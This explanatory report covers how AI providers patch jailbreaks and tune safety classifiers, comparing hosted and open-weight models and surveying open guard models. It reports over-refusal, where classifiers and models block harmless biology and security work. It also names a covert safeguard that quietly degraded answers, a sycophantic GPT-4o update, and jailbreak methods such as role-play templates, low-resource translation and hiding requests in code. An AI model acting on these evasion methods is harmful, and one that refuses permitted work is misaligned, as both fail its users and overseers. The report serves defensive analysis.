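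The categories also affect what Anthropic counts as a false positive, which it defines as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". Penetration testers attack a client's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. If Fable 5 refuses to help one of them, the refusal doesn't count as a false positive, even though the work is legitimate, because the classifier is meant to block it. The company's false positive rate therefore understates how much legitimate security work is blocked.

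A safety margin can be worthwhile even though it blocks some harmless requests. A classifier's scores are imprecise, so if the provider set the boundary exactly where harm begins, small errors would let harmful requests through. But the provider chooses how wide to make the margin, and Anthropic accepted that the wide margin on Fable 5 would frustrate users.

### Narrowing the margin

At launch, Fable 5's classifier blocked almost all biology. Anthropic spent several weeks preparing the August 7 update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and then retrained the classifier. People with everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means, gained the most, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical tasks. Users had the broader classifier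 for about 40 days, not counting the time Fable 5 was offline.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the new cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than the previous ones on Fable 5. Part of that reduction comes from a policy change, since Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. The announcement also describes the 60% as a fall in interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and interventions include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. If the previous safeguards still included the June classifier, some of the improvement may only undo the side effects of that patch.

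Anthropic says that it kept a wider safety margin on Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable, and that the model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

Anthropic published much less about harmful requests that the narrower classifiers might miss. For biology, it says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no rate. For cybersecurity, it commissioned outside attacks on the safeguards and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Critical is the top level of its severity scale, so this result doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks.

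An 85% cut in fallbacks is hard to interpret without a miss rate. Raising the threshold could produce the same cut, but it would let more harmful requests through. Anthropic retrained on more detailed rules, which gives some reason to think it did better than raising the threshold would. To show this, the company would need to publish both error rates, measured on the same requests before and after the update.

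*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 52 models from ten developers answered questions they should refuse and refused questions they should answer. Fifteen specialists wrote 398 biology questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. Many of the 144 are deliberately close to the boundary. The researchers asked each question ten times.

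Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous questions, more than any other model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, refusing about 34 of 144. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The strict Claude models mainly refused harmless questions close to the boundary and refused fewer about general biology.

Even the four strictest models answered some questions they should have refused, and 42–45% of those questions were about one dangerous topic. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that topic. Widening a block around known topics doesn't help with a topic the developer has overlooked.

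Marshall and colleagues tested four of the models again on July 2, a few weeks after the first runs.

| Model | Dangerous questions refused, May | Dangerous questions refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

The share of harmless questions that each model answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Google made Gemini much stricter on dangerous questions, yet it still answered nearly as many harmless ones. Google apparently did this without changing the model's weights, since the API's own filter produced none of Gemini's refusals in May and nearly all of them in July. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became less strict on dangerous questions but answered hardly any more harmless ones. The tests used questions without jailbreaks and don't show why the models changed,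 but they show that a safeguard can weaken within weeks without any obvious benefit to users.

### Hidden safeguards and false positives

A safeguard that Anthropic initially hid from Fable 5 users shows how disclosing a block can lead to more blocking. When the system detected work on cutting-edge AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful. Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* lists the methods as changing the prompt, adjusting the model's parameters, and using steering vectors, which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction.

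*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the covert limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. At 10 million exchanges a day, that would be 3,000. The company had disclosed the practice in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. Researchers found it within hours and objected that they could no longer tell whether a poor answer was the model's best. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

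Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives. According to Leodex, the company explained that it can target a hidden safeguard more narrowly. Visible notices help attackers find wording that works, so the provider also has to block likely rewordings, and some harmless requests will resemble them. With a hidden safeguard, attackers get a worse answer but no clear signal that they need to change anything.

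Anthropic's claim that the hidden version had very few false positives was hard for outsiders to check. Someone who gets a weak answer without an explanation will probably blame the model or their own question rather than report a classifier mistake. The visible version may produce more false positives, but users can now see them and complain.

### Lost abilities, changed behaviour and broken software

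A safeguard can also make a model worse at tasks that aren't on the blocked list. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. When Fable's safeguards intervened, Opus finished the task instead, which Anthropic says probably lowered Fable's score. The five-point gap roughly measures how much the safeguards reduce coding performance, although some of it could be chance.

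Providers sometimes remove an ability from everyone because they have no precise fix. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to five turns per conversation and 50 a day after long conversations had led it to behave erratically. The limit applied regardless of what users asked, so it also cut off long, harmless conversations. Within days, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day.

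Most changes are harder to notice. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions, and both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code.

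The researchers suggest that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, which would explain several of the changes. They could see only the models' answers, so they couldn't establish that a safety update caused the decline. Random variation is an unlikely explanation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that when the researchers asked the same version the same question again, the answers disagreed only 2.8% or 7.0% of the time.

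The same work cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A provider can release a new version under an existing name, so a customer may test one model and then serve another. Tone can change in the same way, as it did with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, which OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

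Formatting mistakes matter most to customers whose software reads the model's answers. If a program can handle only code and the new version of the model adds a sentence of explanation, the program may fail even though a person would find the answer good.

Changes to what the API accepts can also break such software. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped letting new API accounts keep the record of the model's reasoning after editing earlier parts of a conversation, because people were doing this to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic expects the change to affect a small number of customers' integrations. It exempted existing accounts until later models come out and published instructions for adapting.

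### Catching a bad fix

A provider can find much of this damage before release by running the updated system on requests it should answer, but how much it finds depends heavily on which requests it chooses. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares several jailbreak defences on ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions. With two of them, Self-Reminder and RPO, the model refused fewer than 1% of these questions. A provider that tested only ordinary questions would have approved both, but on XSTest they raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points over the unprotected model.

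Over-refusal benchmarks such as XSTest check for this problem with harmless questions like how not to "bomb" a test at school. A good guard can handle most of them; the one in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged 4%. But a guard that handles these questions may still block a virologist's legitimate ones, so a provider needs harmless examples from each field its classifier covers, preferably written by people who work in that field.

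Regression testing means keeping those examples and rerunning them all after every update. When a user reports a wrong block, the provider can add that request to the collection. No set of tests can guarantee that a new prompt is better than the old one, as the Guardian post argues, but a few dozen routine code uploads would probably have exposed the July mistake before release.

After the tests, the provider can release the fix to a small share of users first. On 1% of the earlier 10 million exchanges, or 100,000 a day, a classifier that flags 0.05% produces about 50 flags a day and one that flags 0.38% produces about 380, so staff would notice the difference within hours. They would learn much less about missed misuse, because if one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, that traffic contains only about one a day. A staged release also leaves the jailbreak open for the other 99% of users, which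 may be unacceptable if people are already exploiting it.

The provider should decide before release what would make it reverse the update, such as a doubling of the flag rate or a set number of confirmed wrong blocks. Otherwise, staff have to argue about it while customers wait. Rolling back a safety fix is harder than rolling back an ordinary one because it may reopen the vulnerability. OpenAI could simply restore Guardian's old prompt, but Anthropic could hardly have withdrawn its June classifier in the first week of July, when the government had only just lifted the controls.

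Users can help find the remaining mistakes if they know that a safeguard has intervened. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that when monitors detect suspicious activity in GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI sends the requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. The company first notified users of this switch in a test version of one Codex program and planned to add the notice to the others within days, so some users may have been rerouted without being told. Users can report a mistake with a feedback command.

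Reporting a mistake doesn't by itself restore access. OpenAI directs affected users to regain it by verifying their identity through its Trusted Access programme. The restriction applied to the whole account, so one misread task could also affect someone's other work. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. Checking each flag by hand would be expensive. At two minutes each, 5,000 flags a day would take about 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and 38,000 would take about 158.

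### Shipping broad and narrowing later

Anthropic defends its broad biology block as the alternative to delaying Fable 5 for everyone. Biologists were no worse off than they would have been with a delay, as long as Anthropic improved the classifier just as quickly after release, and everyone else benefited. The case for releasing the model with a broad block is therefore convincing when the alternative is a delay.

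But Anthropic could also have released the model with a narrower, less tested classifier and accepted more risk. The choice depends on how much harm the extra misses could do. Anthropic says Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor help that is not available elsewhere. If that is right, avoiding even a small chance of a catastrophe could justify a few weeks of inconvenience for many people.

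The hardest cases arise when legitimate and dangerous work look the same. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic banned their accounts but said it could not "assert that they intended harm." The cases support caution, because people with expertise were asking for help that could have been misused. They also show how a safeguard could end a scientist's access without anyone establishing that the work was harmful.

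Strict refusals can also block researchers with a legitimate need. Marshall and colleagues would let verified scientists ask 149 of their 398 dangerous questions. Their test gives a model full marks for refusing all 149, although those refusals limit its use to a virologist.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His business may benefit when customers use several models, but his account gives a plausible reason for Anthropic to narrow its safeguards quickly. There is also a safety risk, since customers who leave may choose a model with weaker protection.

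A provider has a better case for broad blocking at launch than for a broad patch later, unless people are already using the jailbreak to do serious harm. Biologists had never had Fable 5's full help, so the launch restrictions didn't interrupt any work that depended on it. But a hurried patch to an existing product can stop a project halfway through, as Guardian's new prompt did for some programmers.

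Anthropic has set up the Life Sciences Verification Program for professional biologists, whose work Fable 5 still reroutes. It gives vetted professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to their work. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, the programme had enrolled its first participants, and only a set of US organisations could use the model.

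## The same jailbreak on frozen local weights

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When an update made GPT-4o flatter users in April 2025, OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model it published that August. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no reliable way to stop anyone from using or sharing a copy.

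### Why the bypass keeps working

If someone finds a universal jailbreak for an open model three months after its release, most of the copies may already exist. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that total downloads of DeepSeek's models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, climbed steeply at first and then levelled off, although the pattern differed for some other models.

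The publisher can ask the site to take the model down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removal is a significant barrier for casual malicious users, but a motivated one can get the file from somebody who kept it or posted it elsewhere. Removal also doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

People often fine-tune an open model for their own purposes, or compress it to fit a smaller computer, and publish the result under a new name. The new model starts from the old weights and can inherit their weaknesses, so a jailbreak for the original may also work on models the original publisher has never heard of.

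The publisher can also train and release a corrected version. On a hosted service, the provider would then send every request to the new weights. But a program on someone's own computer loads whichever file its owner has chosen, and the old file still works. To switch, the owner has to hear about the new version, download it and check that their work still runs. Most owners have little reason to bother, because the jailbreak mainly endangers other people. Conscientious users therefore switch first, and attackers may never switch, because they have a good reason to keep the old file.

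The publisher sees no traffic from local copies, so it can't tell how many copies of the old version are running or whether anyone is exploiting them. It learns only what people choose to post or report.

Holders can also retrain a model until it stops refusing, so they often don't need a jailbreak at all.

### A simple exposure model

A rough calculation shows how much difference the missing patch can make. Let r be the number of jailbreak attempts per day, s the share that succeed before a patch, and q the share that succeed after it. T is the number of days until the patch, and H is the whole period in days. The expected number of successful attempts is:

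hosted model = r·s·T + r·q·(H − T)

frozen weights = r·s·H

Take 100 attempts a day, half of which succeed, and a provider that needs three days to cut the success rate to 0.5%. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. Over a year:

hosted model = 100 × 0.5 × 3 + 100 × 0.005 × 362 = 150 + 181 = 331

frozen weights = 100 × 0.5 × 365 = 18,250

The frozen copy gives attackers about 55 times as many successes as the hosted model. The assumed patch blocks 99% of attacks that would otherwise succeed, about the share Anthropic reports for its June classifier. If the patch instead matched the 93.6% cut that Peng and colleagues achieved against altered strategies, q would be 3.2% and the hosted total would rise to about 1,300.

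Suppose attackers also find a new jailbreak every 30 days, which works half the time and again takes three days to patch. Each 30-day cycle has 3 days with 50 successes each and 27 days with 0.5 each, or 163.5 in total. With a little over twelve cycles in a year, that gives roughly 2,000 successes for the hosted model. The frozen total stays at 18,250, since the first jailbreak never stops working and attackers don't need the others.

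| Illustrative case, 100 attempts a day | Successes in a year |
|---|---|
| Hosted, patch after 3 days | 331 |
| Hosted, patch after 10 days | about 680 |
| Hosted, patch after 3 days, attackers alter the technique | about 1,300 |
| Hosted, new variant every 30 days | about 2,000 |
| Frozen weights | 18,250 |

In this example, a patch that attackers can partly evade allows more additional successful jailbreaks than an extra week's delay does. If new variants keep coming, the provider loses most of its advantage, though the hosted model still has about a ninth as many successful jailbreaks as the frozen copy.

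The yearly totals matter little if an attacker needs only one success. At a 50% success rate, the attacker gets the first answer after about two tries, long before any patch. Even after the patch lowers the rate to 0.5%, 100 attempts a day produce one success every two days on average.

The calculation also assumes that attackers stay with one model. If 80 of the 100 daily attempts move to a frozen model after the provider patches the hosted one, attackers succeed about 14,700 times in the year across both models, only a fifth fewer than without the patch. This matters only if the frozen model's answers are as useful as the hosted model's, as Kimi K2.7's were for the flaws in Amazon's report. Attackers gain nothing by switching if they need an ability that the frozen model lacks.

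The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also look for vulnerabilities in closed models by experimenting on similar open ones, because nobody monitors those experiments. In the calculation, that would shorten the 30 days between variants on the hosted model.

Nobody knows r for local copies. The count also leaves out people who have retrained the model not to refuse, since they get harmful answers without attempting a jailbreak.

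### How well known jailbreaks work on open models

Measurements of s vary widely with the model and with what the tester counts as success. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models, and counted an answer as a success only if it gave concrete, complete content that matched the harmful request. Success rates were generally lower for newer models. A hosted provider can move users to a newer model by retiring the old one, but someone who wants a Llama model can download an older version.

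Smaller models sometimes resisted jailbreaks better than larger ones in the same tests, because they couldn't follow the more complicated jailbreaks and gave incoherent answers. Many people run small models at home because their computers can't handle large ones, so some of the copies in circulation aren't very useful to an attacker, even without good safeguards.

The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares each model's answers to plain harmful prompts with its answers to the same kinds of prompts inside jailbreaks. Across all the systems tested, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Four open models did better than average. The share rose by 3.3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and fell for Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6.

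That is encouraging, but it doesn't make those models safe. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 40% of plain requests and 38% of jailbroken ones. It would do very well on this comparison, but an attacker could often get an unsafe answer just by asking directly. The frozen copy also has to withstand jailbreaks that people discover after its release. Because its weights can't change, the best known jailbreak will keep working, and people may find better ones.

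In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show that a jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on the scoring method. They tested eight attacks on three open models. Attacks that translate the request into a language with little training text succeeded 96.0% of the time by a keyword check, but 2.7% of the time when another language model judged whether the answers were useful. At 100 attempts a day on a frozen model, the first rate gives about 35,000 successes a year and the second about 990.

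If a patch after three days removes 99% of successes, the frozen copy has about 55 times as many successes as the hosted model. This ratio doesn't depend on the starting success rate, s, because s cancels out. A disagreement about scoring therefore changes the jailbreak's estimated harm on either kind of model, but has little effect on the estimated share of successes the patch prevents.

A success rate based on one try also understates what a patient user can get from a local copy. Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 answers to each unchanged request, using the default randomness setting of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. The success rate reached 50% by the stricter judge. A hosted provider would probably notice someone sending the same harmful request 100 times, but a local user needs only electricity and time.

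### How long old versions stay in use

The frozen total also depends on how long people keep the weights. The best recent evidence comes from *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), for which Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the public internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 for computers running Ollama that strangers could reach. They found 152,137 addresses in all and recorded which models each had installed.

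The scans found files labelled as the standard versions of Llama 3 and Mistral on 360 of the 362 days with data. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and had already released successors when the scans began. The counts average about 1,400 addresses a day with Llama 3 installed.

Individual computers didn't last nearly as long. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and only about a tenth on 90 days or more. Much of the persistence therefore seems to come from people setting up new machines with old models, rather than from the same machines running untouched all year. This makes it harder for a publisher to replace a flawed version, since new users keep installing it after a better one is available.

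The scans are limited evidence about jailbreaks. They record which models people had installed, which may differ from what they used, and they miss every laptop that isn't open to the internet. Two machines with the same model label could also have slightly different files.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether people updated Ollama itself after five security fixes. By the last day of the scans, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses with a vulnerable version had upgraded, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. The true upgrade rate is probably higher, because a computer that changed its address would count as gone. After each fix came out, between 882 and 1,796 addresses appeared for the first time with a version that still lacked it. These figures are for software updates rather than new weights. Owners have even more reason to put off replacing a model, because a new one may give different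 answers, while a newer Ollama should give much the same answers as before.

### Open models on other people's servers

Many people use an open model without downloading it, by sending their requests to a cloud company that runs it for them. That company can patch a jailbreak for its customers with most of the methods Anthropic or OpenAI uses on its own models, such as adding filters, editing the system prompt, closing accounts, or switching everyone to a corrected version.

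But the fix covers only one company's copies. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted open models in the last quarter of 2025, using data from AI Ping, the routing service they work on. AI Ping listed 29 providers, 23 of which offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. Providers serve nominally the same model at different prices and speeds, and with different compression and safety layers. The researchers didn't test how well the safety layers worked.

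If 20 of those 23 providers blocked a jailbreak within three days, attackers could move to the other three. The fix would still help, because some people would give up and products built by the 20 providers' customers would be safer. But against a determined attacker, the protection is only as good as that of the least careful host that accepts them as a customer.

Hosted customers are also slow to leave old versions. Among the 16 groups of models that Li and colleagues compared, V3 and R1 received 32% of the requests, while the newer V3.2 received about 25%. They suggest that customers stay with a version they have already tested, though they caution that a snapshot of demand can't establish this. The data come from one service and don't represent the whole market.

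A firm that runs an open model on its own servers is in a similar position to a cloud host. For example, a shop that uses one to answer customers' questions can update its copy, even though the publisher can't. Its customers have no access to the weights and see an ordinary hosted chatbot. The shop also has logs and a reason to read them, since an embarrassing answer would appear under its name.

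The shop will probably be slower to patch than a large developer. It has no bounty programme and may not hear of a jailbreak until the publisher releases a corrected version. If that version is available at once but the shop checks for updates only every 90 days, it will wait 45 days on average. With the earlier numbers, that means about 2,400 successful jailbreaks in a year, seven times as many as with a three-day patch but only about 13% of the total if it never updated. The publisher can't change the shop's copy of the weights, but the shop can replace it. Assigning someone to keep track of new versions would remove most of the exposure for the shop's own product, though it can't do anything about the copy on an attacker's computer.

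### The case against releasing capable weights

If a hosted model's safeguards turn out to be weaker than tests suggested, the company can repair them or withdraw the model after launch, as happened with Fable 5. A company that publishes weights has to anticipate, before release, every jailbreak that people will find later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that developers shouldn't release open models without evaluating the risks, and that these models need extra tests because malicious users can remove the protections. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further, warning that some models might enable acute misuse if released as open weights, even with safeguards.

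Before publishing the weights, the publisher can offer the model as a hosted service, collect the jailbreaks that people find, and train against them. It can also remove dangerous material from the training data. A jailbreak then obtains little about the subject because the model never learned it, and this protection remains after the download. According to the same international report, this kind of filtering resisted harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training.

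Filtering has not always worked. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which it greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but also one in which a version of it had little effect on gpt-oss. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit a harmful ability that is closely tied to a useful one, as attacking computers is to defending them. A model that has learned nothing about how attackers exploit software would be of little use to people who fix vulnerabilities.

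### The case for releasing them

Defenders of open release reply that a model's danger depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already create. If ten downloadable models already answer a question, an eleventh changes little, however easy it is to jailbreak. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights. The agency recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the models and act if their abilities grew.

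Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision, but it can miss risk that builds up over many releases, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each of ten releases raises the total risk by 5% over the one before, every one looks acceptable, but the total ends up 63% higher. The international report makes this objection in general terms. Developers could partly address it by also comparing each model with what was available on some fixed date.

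The NTIA's conclusion is also two years old, and open models have improved a great deal since then. Recent estimates put them several months to about a year behind the best closed models. If that gap holds, an ability that a hosted provider now guards with classifiers will be available in a downloadable model within about a year, unless the publishers hold it back. Patching the hosted model would then mainly give defenders time to prepare.

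Frozen models may also fall out of use as they age. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) traced 62 models through more than 108,000 papers and measured how long each model's use stayed above half its peak. This period was 23% shorter with each later year of release, and whether a model was open or closed made little difference. If attackers behave like scientists, fewer of them will use a given set of weights each year, and the total of 18,250 for frozen weights is too high for later years.

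Attackers can keep using an old model, and ageing doesn't remove anything from its file. Ageing reduces the risk most when the model's knowledge goes out of date. An old model's knowledge of specific software flaws gradually becomes harmless as people fix them, but instructions for making a poison will work as well in ten years as they do now.

Openness also lets outsiders examine a model closely. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the leading edge. Anyone can rerun a jailbreak on the exact weights that a researcher tested, while outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for how often its June classifier blocks Amazon's technique. Closed models benefit too, because their developers frequently adopt methods first developed on open ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But scrutiny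 can't repair the copies already in circulation, so a researcher who publishes a flaw in open weights helps improve the next model while also showing attackers how to exploit the current one.

A clinic that runs a model on its own computers can use it on patients' records without sending the records to another company. The same privacy protects attackers, because the publisher can't see prompts run on other people's computers.

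Local copies also appeal to users because they don't change without notice. Trišović points out that researchers can run archived weights indefinitely, whereas a provider can alter or retire a hosted model on its own schedule and leave them unable to repeat an experiment. A programmer with a local model would not have encountered the false positives from Anthropic's June classifier, and no government order could have switched the model off overnight.

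Companies tend to take the side that suits their business. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed models at the frontier, and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open ones. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models, and Nvidia sells the chips people need to run their own. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, though they don't make either side's arguments wrong.

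Both weak and strong models offer the benefits of privacy, stability and outside research, but the harm from an irreversible mistake grows with what the model can do. The case for publishing a model is therefore good if its worst answers could do only limited harm, even if it's easy to jailbreak. A safeguard that nobody can repair is poor protection for a model that could give an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar tiered approach, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe through rigorous assessment. It also found that developers and governments have no common standard for when to release an advanced model openly.

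## Open guard models for people who host their own models

A publisher can't fix the refusals in copies of a model that people have already downloaded, but whoever runs a copy can run a separate safety classifier alongside it. Several companies publish such classifiers, called guard models, with open weights. Whoever runs the model can replace or retrain the guard while the main model stays frozen.

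### Where the guard goes and what it costs

Suppose a bank runs an open model on its own servers to answer customers' questions. The bank's software sends each question to the guard first. If the guard classifies it as safe, the main model writes an answer, and the guard checks the question and answer together before the customer sees anything. One copy of the guard can do both checks.

Meta's Llama Guard returns "safe" or "unsafe", and adds codes for the kinds of harm it found if the verdict is "unsafe". Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that a deployer can also get a score from the probability the guard assigns to the first token of its verdict, and compare it with a threshold.

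The customer has to wait for these checks. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image guards, warns that an accurate guard can be too slow to be practical. A guard can give a one-word verdict quickly, but some guards write out their reasoning first. At 100 tokens a second, 300 tokens of reasoning add three seconds to each check. If the guard judges only complete answers, the customer also can't read the answer as the model writes it.

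The guard needs memory too. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a guard with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 GB, and one with 1 billion takes up about 2 GB. A graphics card with 24 GB could hold a main model of 8 billion weights alongside the 1-billion-weight guard, but not the 8-billion-weight one. Compression reduces the memory needed. TechInformed reports that the smaller version of OpenAI's guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, fits in 16 GB although it has 21 billion weights, so each weight takes up less than a byte on average. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger version has 117 billion weights and fits on a single H100, an expensive data-centre chip.

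### Some of the guards available

Most guards learn a fixed list of harms in training. OpenAI's guard instead reads a policy that the deployer writes, and NVIDIA's newest one can also enforce custom policies.

| Guard | Released | What counts as unsafe | Languages | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion weights) | April 2025 | A list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry group, plus misuse of code tools | 8 | Llama 4 Community License |
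| gpt-oss-safeguard (21 or 117 billion) | October 2025 | Whatever the deployer's policy prohibits | 14 tested, but only in chat | Apache 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | June 2026 | NVIDIA's own safety criteria or the deployer's policy | 12 in training | OpenMDW 1.1 and Google's Gemma terms |

The release month for Llama Guard 4 comes from a model directory, Design for Online's *Meta* (2026). NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) describes a guard that checks text and a single image and can reason before giving a verdict. LabIndex's *nemotron 3.5 content safety*, a third-party summary, adds that the guard can handle about 140 languages it was not specifically trained on.

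An earlier NVIDIA guard with 8 billion weights covers 23 categories and nine languages, according to NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*. Google's ShieldGemma has text versions with 2 and 9 billion weights and an image version with 4 billion. IBM's Granite Guardian has 5 or 8 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard ranges from 0.6 to 8 billion.

A guard's licence can rule it out for some users. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use and modify gpt-oss-safeguard, but Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* says that model's licence doesn't grant the usual rights to companies based in the European Union. A French bank, for example, would need a different guard.

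### Waiting for a new release

The simplest update is to download the publisher's next version. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) traces how Llama Guard grew from six categories of harm to the 13 hazards on the MLCommons list. The text version of Llama Guard 3 had 14 categories. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a single model that replaces separate guards for text and images but adds no languages.

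A new version may not work with the deployer's existing software. *Llama Guard*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a library that supports Llama Guard 3 but deliberately excludes version 4, whose image processing needs different software. The deployer also has to set the threshold again.

The deployer can't control when the next version arrives or what it fixes. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* (2026) gives March 16 as the guard's release date, and NVIDIA released version 3.5 on June 2, 78 days later. Someone who found a jailbreak the day after the March release could have used it against the guard for 11 weeks, and version 3.5 might not have stopped it either.

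### Fine-tuning the guard

A deployer who doesn't want to wait can train the guard on examples of the new jailbreak, as Peng and colleagues did with Llama Guard 2. The guard in *DARWIN* is Qwen3Guard with extra training, and it still let through nearly all the prompts in six standard sets of harmless prompts.

Yang and colleagues show why a deployer might need to do this. One version of Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded harmful requests, but 50% when they put the requests inside a role-play template and 20% when they hid them in program code. When they later trained Llama Guard on new kinds of attack, it typically reached its best performance on each after four small updates. An open guard can therefore quickly learn to catch a new kind of attack if the deployer has examples of it.

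But fine-tuning creates a private version of the guard that the deployer has to maintain. When Meta or Alibaba publishes a better guard, it won't include the deployer's changes, so someone has to repeat the training. A deployer should therefore keep the training examples as well as the finished guard.

### Editing a written policy

gpt-oss-safeguard avoids retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that receives a policy and a piece of content together, then returns a judgement and the reasoning behind it. If the bank adds a rule against writing messages that impersonate its staff, the rule applies from the next request. The bank can read the reasoning to see how the guard interpreted the rule, and reword it if the guard misunderstood.

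OpenAI recommends this approach when a harm is changing quickly or the deployer has few examples, but acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate. Reasoning about every message also takes a lot of computing power. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. A bank could save computing power as OpenAI does with biology, by using a small, fast guard to select which messages gpt-oss-safeguard examines.

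OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports that the larger guard was 46.3% accurate and the smaller one 43.6% when they had to apply several policies to each item. Their accuracy on individual policies was higher, because one mistake on any policy made the whole item wrong. A guard that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right 47% of the time.

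Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested how well guard models apply a policy as it gets more complicated. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations and asked each model to list every rule that the conversation broke. The first policy had independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, such as a rule that applies only if the user faces a deadline. The third expressed similar rules in invented terms, so that the model couldn't rely on what it had already learned about safety. The table shows how often each model's list was exactly right.

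| Policy | Average number of rules | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 29 | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| Invented terms | 33 | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

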